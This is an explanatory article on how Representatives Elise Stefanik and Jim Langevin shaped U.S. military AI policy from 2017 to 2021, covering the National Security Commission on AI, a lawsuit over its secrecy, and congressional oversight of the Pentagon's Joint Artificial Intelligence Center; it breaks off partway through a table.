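# Elise Stefanik and Jim Langevin on Artificial Intelligence: The House Armed Services Emerging Threats Subcommittee, 2017 to 2021

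## Who were Stefanik and Langevin, and what could their subcommittee do?

Elise Stefanik, a Republican from northern New York, and Jim Langevin, a Democrat from Rhode Island, were the two senior members for new military technology on the House Armed Services Committee from January 2017 to May 2021. The committee writes defense policy for the U.S. House of Representatives and oversees the Pentagon, and it hands much of the detailed work to subcommittees. Their subcommittee on emerging threats covered cyberwarfare, special operations, military research and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Stefanik chaired it for the first two years. After Democrats won the House, Langevin became chair and Stefanik became the senior minority member. Stefanik introduced the bill behind the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the Commission), a temporary advisory body that Congress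 created in 2018. She and Langevin also questioned officials about the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office the Pentagon opened that year to put AI to use across the armed services.

### Two routes to military technology

Langevin had much more experience. He represented Rhode Island's 2nd District from 2001 through 2022, according to Government Technology, and specialized in cybersecurity. He co-founded the Congressional Cybersecurity Caucus, an informal group of members interested in the subject. By January 2019 he had spent eight years as the subcommittee's senior Democrat, according to the announcement in Progressive Charlestown's *Langevin to Chair Armed Services Subcommittee that Oversees Cybersecurity* (2019), so he had held that post for about six years when Stefanik arrived as chair. He also sat on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which worked on national cyber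 strategy. That commission is easy to confuse with the AI Commission, another temporary body from the same period, which Langevin oversaw but did not belong to.

Stefanik's background was in party politics and defense budget advocacy. She worked in George W. Bush's White House from 2006 to 2009, ran debate preparation for Paul Ryan, the Republican vice-presidential nominee in 2012, and handled communications for the Foreign Policy Initiative, a think tank that campaigned against automatic cuts to the defense budget. She won her seat in November 2014 at age 30, becoming the youngest woman elected to Congress at that time, according to the Catt Center's *Elise Stefanik*. Her district included Fort Drum, home of the Army's 10th Mountain Division, and one of her first causes was protecting the base from troop cuts.

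In her first term, Stefanik was vice chair of the subcommittee on military readiness and, by her office's account, the only first-term member among the negotiators on the yearly defense bill. The Office of Rep. Elise Stefanik's *Biography*, from the end of that term, lists nine policy interests, including Fort Drum, farming, energy and trade with Canada, but not military technology. In her second term, she became chair of the Emerging Threats subcommittee and also held a seat on the House Intelligence Committee, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Congresswoman Elise Stefanik*. Her interest in AI seems to have begun after she became chair, although a biography written for voters may leave out a good deal.

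### Hearings, and who controls them

A subcommittee's chair comes from the party that holds the House majority. The chair decides which hearings to hold, presides over them, and has the main say in the subcommittee's draft of the defense bill. The ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, speaks second and negotiates for that party, but cannot call an official hearing or schedule a vote. The chair's party also has a majority of the subcommittee's members. At the end of 2018 the subcommittee had nine Republicans, eight Democrats and an empty seat. That margin seems to have mattered little on AI, because Stefanik and Langevin backed the same main proposals whichever of them was chair.

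The hearing of December 11, 2018, whose transcript the House Armed Services Committee published as *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019), followed the usual pattern. Stefanik opened with a statement on why the subject mattered and what Congress had already done. Langevin then listed what he wanted to learn, including how the JAIC would work with the armed services. The two witnesses were Lisa Porter, a senior research official, and Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer (CIO), who ran its information technology and oversaw the JAIC. Both had submitted written testimony, and Stefanik asked them to keep their spoken remarks to five minutes. She then asked the first questions. Rick Larsen, a Democrat from Washington State, sent more questions in writing after the hearing.

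Hearings give members only indirect influence over the Pentagon. What members say there does not bind it, but officials have to explain themselves on the record to people who will help write the next defense law.

### How a defense authorization act is made

That law is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year to set defense policy and authorize military spending. Because it almost always passes, members add proposals to it that would probably fail as separate bills, such as the one that created the Commission.

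In the House, work on the annual defense bill starts in the subcommittees. Each drafts a set of provisions on its own subjects, called its "mark". The full Armed Services Committee combines these marks with its chairman's own text, debates amendments and votes. The bill then goes to the whole House, where any member may propose a floor amendment, though the Rules Committee decides which ones get a vote. In June 2026, Stefanik's office reported in *Stefanik Advances Historic Wins for Fort Drum, Rome Labs, Upstate New York* that she had just voted to send the fiscal year 2027 bill out of committee and that the full House would take it up next.

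The Senate meanwhile writes its own version. Negotiators from both chambers settle the differences in a conference and produce a single text, which each chamber must accept or reject as a whole. In some years, the leaders of the two Armed Services committees do this informally, without a conference. The president then signs or vetoes the bill.

Provisions can be added or dropped late in this process. In September 2020, Stefanik said that she and Langevin had sponsored 11 amendments to that year's bill on the Commission's advice, and Langevin gave the same number for the House version (House Armed Services Committee, *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort*, 2021). At a hearing the following March, he put the number in the finished law at 13 (House Armed Services Committee, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial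 Intelligence*, 2021). If both figures count the same kind of thing, at least two provisions were added after the House voted.

In December 2025, after negotiators dropped a provision from a defense bill, Stefanik, who had championed the provision, accused the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, of lying about it (Izaguirre, 2025, *Rep. Stefanik ends her campaign for New York governor*). Soon afterwards, following a call with Johnson and President Trump, she announced that the bill would include the provision after all.

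### Authorizing money and providing it

An authorization act can create a program and set the amount that Congress approves for it, but the money comes from a separate appropriations act, which a different committee drafts.

The Commission ran into this gap almost at once. Langevin, one of its backers, told the December 2018 hearing that Congress had "successfully authorized" it in August, and he asked how the Pentagon planned to find funding and resources for it.

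Press releases tend to blur the distinction. In June 2026 Stefanik's office announced that she had "secured" $10 million for research on quantum entanglement, a possible basis for secure military communications. At that stage she had only a committee's approval, and the full House, the Senate and the appropriators still had to act.

### What the subcommittee could not do

With the agreement of the rest of Congress, Stefanik and Langevin could write laws governing a Pentagon office, but their subcommittee could not run one. A statute can require a plan or a regular report, move an office under a different superior, or cut the amount authorized for it. Section 238 of the fiscal year 2019 act, for instance, required the Secretary of Defense to draw up a strategic plan for AI. Deasy testified that Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered the establishment of the JAIC in June 2018.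 Stefanik and Langevin had no authority to pick its director or choose its projects.

The subcommittee also could not regulate AI companies. It oversaw Defense Department policies and programs, so it had no authority over a firm that sold AI products to the public but not to the military. Rules for the commercial market belong mainly to other committees, such as Energy and Commerce in the House. The defense bill does set conditions for companies that sell to the Pentagon. According to Stefanik, one provision in the House committee's fiscal year 2027 bill would bar defense companies from Pentagon contracts if they work with Chinese military companies. A company can avoid such a condition by not selling to the Pentagon.

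### The exchange of roles, 2017 to 2021

| Period | Subcommittee | Chair | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 to January 2019 (115th Congress) | Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Stefanik | Langevin |
| January 2019 to January 2021 (116th Congress) | Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Langevin | Stefanik |
| February to May 2021 (117th Congress) | Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems | Langevin | Stefanik |

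Democrats won the House in November 2018, but the old Congress sat until early January, so Stefanik, a Republican, was still presiding on December 11.

When Langevin took over, the subcommittee added "Intelligence" to its name. The January 2019 announcement listed its subjects as cybersecurity and cyber forces, intelligence, science and technology, special operations, counterterrorism and efforts against weapons of mass destruction. AI was not listed separately and fell under science and technology. Eric Snelgrove, a professional staff member, worked for the subcommittee under both chairs.

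In February 2021 the Armed Services Committee divided these responsibilities between two new subcommittees. Ruben Gallego of Arizona led the one on intelligence and special operations, as MeriTalk's *Cyber Committee Rosters for 117th Congress* reported, and Langevin led the one on cyber and technology. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Smith, Langevin Announce New Subcommittee for the 117th Congress*, Langevin and Adam Smith, the full committee's chairman, said they wanted "a more targeted focus" on technology. Langevin's subcommittee now had "Artificial Intelligence Policy and Programs" on its list of subjects. Stefanik became its ranking Republican the same month, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Stefanik named to two Armed Services subcommittees* (2021).

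The arrangement lasted about three months. In May 2021 House Republicans removed Liz Cheney of Wyoming, who had been Stefanik's vice chair on the subcommittee in 2018, as chair of the House Republican Conference, the organization of all the party's House members. They elected Stefanik to replace her. Mike Rogers of Alabama, the senior Republican on Armed Services, then gave Stefanik's cyber post to Jim Banks of Indiana. Inside Defense reported the change, and Nextgov's *Quick Hits* (2021) carried the news that month. Banks knew the field from serving on the subcommittee under Langevin in the previous Congress.

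### The Senate subcommittee with the same name

The Senate Armed Services Committee had its own Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities, which is easy to confuse with the House one. In 2019 its chair was Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and its ranking member was Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. It held a hearing on the Pentagon's AI work on March 12, 2019, with witnesses including Lieutenant General John Shanahan, the JAIC's director. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021) is the record of that hearing. Stefanik and Langevin, as House members, had no part in it.

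By then the House subcommittee had changed its name, so the shorter name in a document about 2019 or 2020 most likely refers to the Senate subcommittee. The dates are also easy to confuse, because Langevin and Stefanik held their joint hearing on the Commission's final report exactly two years later, on March 12, 2021.

### Where they are in December 2026

Stefanik will be in the House for a few more weeks. After 2021 she stayed in the Republican leadership. Donald Trump chose her as ambassador to the United Nations in 2024, then withdrew the nomination because the Republican majority in the House was so thin. She ran for governor of New York but left the race on December 19, 2025, and announced that she would not seek another term in Congress. She said she planned to spend more time with her young son and family. In June 2026 she was still a senior member of the Armed Services Committee.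 Anthony Constantino, also a Republican, won her seat in the November election and will succeed her in January 2027, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Anthony Constantino wins election to U.S. House* (2026).

Langevin retired from Congress in January 2023 after 11 terms. Brown University appointed him a senior fellow at its Watson Institute for International and Public Affairs, as Progressive Charlestown's *University announcements* (2023) reported. Later that year he helped launch a cybersecurity institute at Rhode Island College, where he had studied. He is its distinguished chair, according to Rhode Island College's *Institute for Cybersecurity & Emerging Technologies*. The institute trains students and working professionals. It also runs a state AI Hub, which offers Rhode Islanders free resources on using AI responsibly and plans a summit for early 2027.

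## How did Stefanik's bill become a national commission, and what came of it?

The House never voted on Stefanik's bill, but the bill's main ideas became law in August 2018 as section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. By then a senator had proposed a larger version, and Congress had narrowed the subject to national security and defense. The Commission worked until October 2021. It sent Congress recommendations with draft legislation, and Stefanik and Langevin put some of them into later defense bills.

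### The bill of March 2018

Stefanik introduced H.R. 5356 on March 20, 2018, a little over a year after she became chair. The bill, U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), proposed an independent 11-member commission to review advances in AI and advise the president and Congress. The commission would be able to spend up to $10 million of the Pentagon's authorized funds. It would have 180 days to produce a first report and a year to produce a full one, and it would close on October 1, 2020.

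Under Stefanik's bill, the Pentagon and the defense committees would have filled every seat on the commission. The Secretary of Defense would have appointed three members, and the chair and ranking member of each chamber's Armed Services Committee would have appointed two each. Stefanik and Langevin would have appointed none, because the bill gave that power to the leaders of the full committees. Anyone who missed the 90-day deadline would have lost their appointments, and the commission would have shrunk by that number.

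The bill listed ten subjects. Five concerned competition: the country's position in AI, ways to keep a technological lead, foreign investment, research funding, and the recruitment of talent. Another four covered military risks, ethics, the sharing of training data, and the privacy and security of data. The last covered anything else relevant to the common defense.

Five Republicans and three Democrats cosponsored the bill, according to ProPublica's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018). Bill Sponsor's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) lists a Rhode Island Democrat among the supporters, presumably Langevin, although the state's only other House member, David Cicilline, was also a Democrat.

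The bill had support from both parties but stalled in committee. Because it touched on education, foreign affairs, science and commerce as well as defense, it went to five committees. Armed Services referred it to Stefanik's own subcommittee the next day, and two other committees eventually referred it to their subcommittees. ProPublica records no action after that.

### Ernst's larger version

On May 9, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, introduced a Senate bill, S. 2806, with Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat. Much of its wording matches Stefanik's, including the five-part definition of AI, the $10 million limit and the closing date. Ernst's staff evidently worked from the House text or from a draft the two offices shared.

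Ernst's bill mainly changed who would choose the commissioners. Its text, U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), provided for 15 members. The Secretary of Defense would appoint two and the Secretary of Commerce one. The chairs and senior minority members of six committees would appoint the other 12. These were the Armed Services, Intelligence and main commerce committees in each chamber. The Pentagon and the Armed Services committees would fill only six of the 15 seats, compared with all 11 in Stefanik's bill.

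Ernst's bill also added four topics for the commission to study: workers displaced by AI, intellectual property theft, law enforcement's use of AI, and the acquisition of military AI by non-state groups. It required one of the commission's two leaders to be an economist or an expert in the U.S. economy. The commission's reports had to be public, though they could have classified annexes, and commissioners who disagreed could publish dissents.

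### Into the defense act

Stefanik then turned to the defense bill, which was due for debate in the House. Her amendment is dated May 22, 2018, the same day as the last recorded action on H.R. 5356. The amendment's filename includes both her name and Langevin's, a sign that they were working on it together.

House and Senate negotiators finished their compromise on July 23. They replaced the Senate's entire text with a new one, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report and Explanatory Material Statement on H.R. 5515* (2018). President Trump signed the act on August 13 at Fort Drum, in Stefanik's district.

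| | H.R. 5356, March 2018 | S. 2806, May 2018 | Section 1051, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Who appoints them | Secretary of Defense and leaders of two committees | Two secretaries and leaders of six committees | Two secretaries and leaders of six committees |
| Purpose | National security, including economic risk | National and economic security | National security and defense |
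| Data privacy | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Managing AI as it evolves | Not listed | Listed | Listed, for national security and defense |
| Reports | To the president and Congress | Public, with classified annexes allowed | Public, with classified annexes allowed |
| Spending limit | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Closing date | October 1, 2020 | October 1, 2020 | October 1, 2020 |

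The enacted version took its appointments, its public reports and the item on managing AI from Ernst's bill, or at least from a draft like it, but its subject was narrower than either bill's. Stefanik's bill had covered the sharing of training data in "related data-driven industries". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018), a law firm's summary from that August, shows that the act covered only industries connected with national security and defense, and that it limited ethics in the same way.

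So leaders of the commerce committees helped choose the members of a commission that was no longer supposed to study the wider economy. Committee jurisdiction may explain this. A broad economic mandate would have put much of the work outside the Armed Services committees' jurisdiction, and sharing the appointments gave other committees a reason not to object. But there is no direct evidence that the committees made such a bargain.

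Stefanik and Langevin later claimed credit for the Commission in a 2021 statement, reproduced as Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security Clear Key Committee*, which says they "created the NSCAI in 2018". Stefanik did introduce the first bill, and the amendment ties Langevin to the effort, but Ernst and Cortez Masto had proposed the 15-member design before Stefanik filed it.

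Congress later postponed the Commission's closing date by a year. The Commission stopped work in October 2021, according to C4ISRNET's *Lawmakers propose technology competitiveness council to champion US innovation* (2022).

### The risks in the mandate

Congress told the Commission to find ways "to advance the development" of AI for national security and defense. Risk was a smaller part of the job. One item covered the dangers of American and foreign military AI under the law of armed conflict and international humanitarian law, which limit how states may fight. It also covered "escalation dynamics", the ways AI could make a crisis or a war grow faster than leaders intend. A separate item covered ethics.

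No item mentioned loss of control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. The closest item covered AI's evolution and, in the wording of Ernst's bill, "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology". A commissioner worried about control could have raised it under that item or the catch-all, but the act did not require anyone to.

The bills and the act both define AI to include systems that can perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight." Lawmakers used the phrase to specify which systems the Commission should study, not to warn about them.

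### Fifteen commissioners

The Commission's first report was due in February 2019, but its members did not hold their first full meeting until March. To speed things up, the Pentagon agreed to help with staffing, office space and contracts, according to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organizations.

Republicans controlled both chambers in 2018, so the administration and Republican committee chairs filled nine of the commission's 15 seats and Democrats filled six. The commissioners chose Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as chair, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, as vice chair. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* lists the other 13 members.

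Four of the 13 worked for large technology companies. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz led research at Microsoft, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud division. Christopher Darby headed In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that backs technology for U.S. intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie had been its first chief executive.

Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Kenneth Ford of a Florida research institute and William Mark of the research organization SRI International were working scientists. José-Marie Griffiths was president of Dakota State University. Mignon Clyburn, Jason Matheny and Katharina McFarland had held senior government posts in communications, intelligence research and military purchasing.

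Only five of the Commission's 15 members came from the big technology companies, but critics objected that technology executives dominated it. Schmidt, one of the five, chaired the Commission, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all had an interest in selling cloud computing to the government. A recommendation that the Pentagon adopt AI faster was likely to be good for their business, whatever its merits. Nobody on the Commission came from a privacy or civil liberties organization.

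The executives' companies were doing much of the most advanced AI work, and a commission without the executives would have known less about it. That is a good reason to include them, but a weaker reason to let them lead. The criticism later became more personal. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI companies while chairing the Commission, and a spokesperson replied that he had followed all the rules.

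### From recommendations to law

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence sent Congress material in stages, timed to the yearly defense bill. Advisory commissions often publish a report and close, leaving Congress to work out what to do with it. The commission's first broad assessment, the *Interim Report*, came out in November 2019. It included a plan for an AI workforce and discussed what made it hard for the Pentagon and technology companies to do business with each other.

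The more useful document for lawmakers followed in March 2020. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *NSCAI First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) had six headings:

- more money for AI research
- faster use of AI in the Defense Department
- a stronger AI workforce
- American leadership in computer hardware and 5G networks
- cooperation with allies
- ethical and responsible AI

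One appendix set out the funding, and another contained draft legislative language that a member of Congress who agreed with a proposal could start from. The Commission also advised on where to place the JAIC within the Pentagon.

The Commission influenced the final act for fiscal year 2021, but it is hard to say how many of the 11 provisions that Stefanik and Langevin backed in the House's bill became law. Langevin's later figure of 13 is a total for the final act, so it includes provisions from elsewhere and does not show whether all 11 survived. The Vote Smart statement says only that the two members worked to include "several" of the interim recommendations.

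A count of provisions is also a rough measure of influence, because an order to write a study counts the same as a change in who runs an office.

The Commission's final report, published on March 1, 2021, warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. Eleven days later, Langevin and Stefanik held their hearing on the report jointly with the national security subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee.

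The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's draft report of January 2021 covered some subjects that Congress had left out of the mandate. It had a chapter on privacy, civil liberties and civil rights, and another on intellectual property, which only Ernst's bill had listed. The mandate's catch-all item evidently let the commissioners add such subjects. On risks, the draft had a chapter of about nine pages on autonomous weapons and a shorter one on "justified confidence" in AI systems, meaning when people have good reason to rely on them. Half of the 16 chapters were about winning the technology competition.

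Later in 2021 the two members tried again, and the House Armed Services Committee accepted nearly a dozen of their amendments to the fiscal year 2022 defense bill. All were taken from the Commission's recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*. They included goals for the Pentagon's readiness to use AI and a review of new ways to write contracts. Others would create a Chief Digital Recruiting Officer to help the Pentagon hire and keep technical staff, and require a strategy for competing over information, including how AI helps to spread it. Like most of the Commission's proposals, these were meant to help the Pentagon adopt AI, and they placed few limits on its use.

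Some ideas in the commission's final report were too broad for the Pentagon to carry out alone. In June 2022, lawmakers responded to the report with a separate bill to create a national council on technology competitiveness. The council would have had a year to write a national strategy, according to C4ISRNET.

### The lawsuit over secrecy

The Commission did most of its work in private during its first year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, asked for the Commission's records and access to its meetings, and sued in September 2019. EPIC relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires groups that advise the government to open their meetings and publish their papers, with some exceptions.

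Judge Trevor McFadden, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled in December 2019 that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the Commission, largely because of how Congress had set it up. The Act covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and section 1051 had placed the Commission in that branch as an "independent establishment". Stefanik's bill of March 2018 already contained both features. Nothing suggests that she chose them with open records in mind, but they gave EPIC grounds for its case.

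The government then argued that a body could not be both an agency and an advisory committee, so the open-meetings law could not also apply. McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020. The Commission began holding public meetings the next month, and a draft of its final report circulated weeks before the finished version.

The ruling came after the commissioners had worked out their March 2020 recommendations in private and sent them to Congress with draft legislation. Section 1051 had provided for public reports, but not for public access to the discussions behind them.

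### Houlahan's proposal for a standing commission

In June 2026 Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, proposed an amendment to the fiscal year 2027 defense bill that would create a standing commission on AI. Unlike the first commission, it would have no fixed closing date. It would have 12 members, belong to the legislative branch, and be exempt from both laws that EPIC had used.

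U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023) gives the text of a recent model for this, the law that set up a similar commission for biotechnology, also with 12 members and in the legislative branch. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress or its own offices, so a commission there can speak more freely with companies and intelligence officials. It also answers more directly to the lawmakers it advises. But outsiders would have no legal right to see who had lobbied a permanent body whose drafts might become law. That lack of access would be a serious loss if its members again included executives from companies that sell AI to the government.

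Houlahan's amendment does not seem to have reached the House floor. The House Rules Committee allowed votes only on amendments that it had selected and printed. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists amendments numbered up to 320, none of them under Houlahan's name, but it skips number 43, so there is a small chance that Houlahan's is the missing one. The House did adopt Stefanik's amendment number 288, on cheap weapons and autonomous systems, by voice vote as part of a large package.

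Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text. Negotiators could add a commission then, but Houlahan would have to persuade them without a House floor vote supporting it.

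## How did they oversee the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center?

Stefanik and Langevin oversaw the JAIC mainly by questioning officials and requiring regular reports. The biggest change they backed was in the fiscal year 2021 defense authorization act, which made the center report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, instead of the Chief Information Officer. The Pentagon had created the JAIC on its own authority, and in 2022 it folded the center into a larger office.

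### The Pentagon moved first

The idea of a central AI office came from outside Congress. In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers then led by Eric Schmidt, recommended a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research, according to GovAI's *JAIC*.

Stefanik's subcommittee proposed something more modest, an AI policy and oversight council, in its draft for the fiscal year 2019 defense bill, which appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 5515—FY19 National Defense Authorization Bill* (2018). The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who runs the Pentagon's research, would have set up the council to improve policies and procedures across the department.

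On June 27, 2018, a few weeks after that draft, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of the JAIC and put it under Dana Deasy, the CIO. (Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who later directed the center, is a different person.) The center was to develop shared standards, tools and data for the whole department, while the armed services and agencies kept authority over their own projects below $15 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). The Pentagon wanted the first projects to start within 90 days. It also planned for the JAIC to take over Project Maven, a program that used AI to sort through drone video, according to Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018).

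Section 238 became law almost seven weeks after Shanahan's order, so it cannot have created the JAIC. The fiscal year 2021 act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), defines the center as the one established under the June 27 memorandum.

Section 238 came from the Senate's bill, and the House bill had no similar provision, according to the negotiators' statement, which the House Rules Committee (2018) posted that July. Either the House bill no longer included the subcommittee's council by then, or the negotiators did not consider it similar. House negotiators added guidance on governance and oversight, a definition of AI, and new deadlines. At the December hearing, Stefanik gave section 238 as an example of how "this committee" had acted to organize the Pentagon's AI work, though it was a Senate proposal that the House had amended.

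The final text gave the Secretary of Defense a year to name a senior official to coordinate the department's AI work. That official had to write a detailed strategic plan and work with companies and universities, according to Inside Global Tech (2018), a law firm's blog. According to CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, the plan had to cover recruiting and keeping skilled people, and the department had to develop ethical and legal policies alongside the technology.

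The Senate had wanted the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to coordinate the Pentagon's AI work. The final version let the Secretary of Defense choose the coordinator, so the Pentagon could keep the JAIC under the chief information officer. It also meant that two senior officials could each claim responsibility for AI.

### The center that Deasy described

Deasy gave the fullest early account of the JAIC at the hearing on December 11, 2018. He had recently told several hundred companies that the center was "open for business." It had nearly 30 people, ten of them recently brought in from the armed services. The Pentagon had about 600 AI projects at the time and expected the center to cost $1.7 billion over six years, according to Futurism.

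In his written statement to the House Armed Services Committee, Deasy divided the work into two types of project. A "national mission initiative" addressed a problem that several services shared, and the JAIC would usually run it with a team drawn from across the department. A "component mission initiative" belonged to a single service or agency, which would run it with the JAIC's tools and advice.

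One of the first national projects was predictive maintenance, which uses data to estimate when a part will fail so that mechanics can replace it in time. The JAIC started with the Army's H-60 helicopters because they had produced enough data to train a system and the return on investment would be easy to define. Another project adapted Maven's tools for hurricanes and wildfires, to help rescuers search faster and decide where to send supplies. The other initial projects were Maven's own video analysis and a system for spotting intruders on Pentagon networks.

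All of this depended on a computing system the Pentagon did not yet have. Deasy wanted an "enterprise cloud", computing power and storage the whole department could use, including field units with poor connections. He called the AI and cloud plans "mutually dependent", which was a real argument for putting the JAIC under the CIO, because one person would then be responsible for both. But a delay to the cloud would also delay the JAIC's plans to spread its tools.

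Deasy explained the limits of the center's power only in writing. The JAIC would coordinate every AI project above $15 million, but it would not control how the services carried out their projects or spent their AI money. It could press them to use common tools and test their systems rigorously. He expected the center to take a larger role "when properly resourced," but gave no date.

### An hour of questions

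The hearing lasted one hour, until votes on the House floor ended it. Langevin began by recalling a roundtable with industry that June, where he had complained of a "disjointed, ad hoc approach" to AI policy across the Pentagon. Shanahan created the JAIC at about the same time, and Langevin now said he was pleased with some of the progress since. He still wanted to know how the CIO and the research office would share responsibility for AI.

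Lisa Porter, the research official, testified that the JAIC would handle near-term work. The Defense Innovation Unit, which looks for useful commercial technology, would cover the next year or two, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) would work on harder, longer-term problems. The JAIC would report back on how new tools performed in use.

Langevin had less success when he asked what Deasy was doing to make sure that the Defense Department owned the data collected under its authority. Ownership matters because a company that controls the data behind a military system can charge for access to it or make it hard for the Pentagon to hire a competitor. Deasy instead talked at length about finding reliable sources, removing duplicates and setting standard formats.

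"You didn't answer my question," Langevin told Deasy, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript. Deasy then said it was too early, and that the JAIC would take ownership questions case by case and develop a policy from what it learned. The subcommittee found out that the Pentagon had no general policy for the JAIC to follow, but did not get a deadline for one.

Ralph Abraham, a Louisiana Republican and doctor, then asked who owned the algorithms. Deasy said that companies would own some of the commercial ones, as they did in Maven. Abraham urged him to settle the rules before the systems existed, and mentioned a messy dispute over the patent on a drug that a Veterans Affairs physician had developed.

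In the second round, Langevin asked about standards to protect data from tampering and about a common vocabulary for AI. Deasy said a newly hired chief data officer was helping to identify problem data, starting with office functions. Porter warned that adversaries would try to corrupt the data the Pentagon used to train its systems. Neither answered the vocabulary question, although section 238 had just given the department a legal definition of AI.

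Stefanik asked how the JAIC would absorb the hundreds of AI projects already under way, and which of them offered the best lessons. Deasy replied that some of these projects were closer to ordinary business analytics than to machine learning. He said the JAIC would reduce duplication of tools and methods, and gave predictive maintenance as an example because the Defense Innovation Unit had already found commercial products for it.

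That was a reasonable warning about the numbers, but Stefanik still did not learn how many real AI projects there were or when the JAIC would deal with them. The written statement contained the more important part of the answer, which was that the JAIC would not absorb most of the projects because the services would keep control of their own work and money. Stefanik did not raise this, though she had little time for a follow-up.

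Two other members got more concrete answers. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, asked whether the Pentagon's purchasing rules needed to change. Deasy said yes, because the rules often required him to describe a finished product years ahead, while he was trying to plan 90 or 120 days ahead and adjust as he went. Rick Larsen asked in writing whether recruits were ready to work with AI. Deasy replied that the skills shortage was "critical" and that the department should build a workforce of several thousand people with AI-specific skills.

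### Reports and training

Langevin became chair three weeks later. His subcommittee's draft for fiscal year 2020, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 2500—FY20 National Defense Authorization Bill* (2019), turned several questions from the hearing into reporting requirements. It would require the Secretary of Defense to report twice a year on the JAIC's staffing, hiring and investment priorities, and on its work with the military services, universities, companies and foreign partners.

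The draft also required a strategy for teaching service members about AI, with a plan for the courses, within 270 days. In another provision, the committee observed that the Pentagon was investing in AI and other new weapons technology without "a cohesive policy" on how to develop and use it. It proposed giving the Secretary 180 days to set up a process to keep policy up to date with the technology.

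The report on the JAIC became section 260 of the final act, and the education strategy became section 256. The Pentagon released the strategy in September 2020, about nine months after the act became law. Larsen told a hearing that week that the strategy focused on teaching service members the basics of AI and how it might apply to their work.

A reporting requirement is a fairly weak tool. It can show that an office lacks staff or money but doesn't supply either, and it depends on members and their staff reading the reports and acting on them.

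### Who should the JAIC answer to?

The JAIC's place in the Pentagon was a harder problem. The center needed data and cooperation from services that did not report to the CIO, and an official closer to the Secretary could settle disputes more easily.

Robert Work, the Commission's vice chair, made this case to the subcommittee on September 17, 2020. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former Pentagon official, had noted that commissions had already given the department plenty of advice, and asked what structural change would get new technology into use. Work said that the services should keep experimenting but that the effort also needed "a strong top-down push." He argued that the CIO should manage the cloud and data infrastructure, while the JAIC should lead on applications and report to the department's top leaders.

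Work knew the job because he had been Deputy Secretary himself. Langevin's subcommittee had already written the change he recommended into a draft dated April 29, 2020, which appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *H R 6395—FY21 National Defense Authorization Bill*. The Commission had sent Congress its own advice on the JAIC's position a month earlier, which may be where the subcommittee got the idea. By July the full House bill also had sections on the JAIC's activities and on a board of directors for it, as the Congressional Record (2020) shows. The House still had to negotiate the change with the Senate when Work testified in support of it.

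It survived in a weaker form:

| | Subcommittee draft, April 2020 | Work's advice, September 2020 | Final act, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC answers to | Deputy Secretary | Secretary, who could delegate to the Deputy | Deputy Secretary, for two years |
| CIO's part | Administrative duties, if the Deputy delegated them | Cloud, data and infrastructure | No authority over the JAIC during the two years |
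| Board | Directors from inside and outside the Pentagon | Not discussed | Outside advisers only |
| Steering group of senior officials | None | Recommended | Permitted, until October 2024 |

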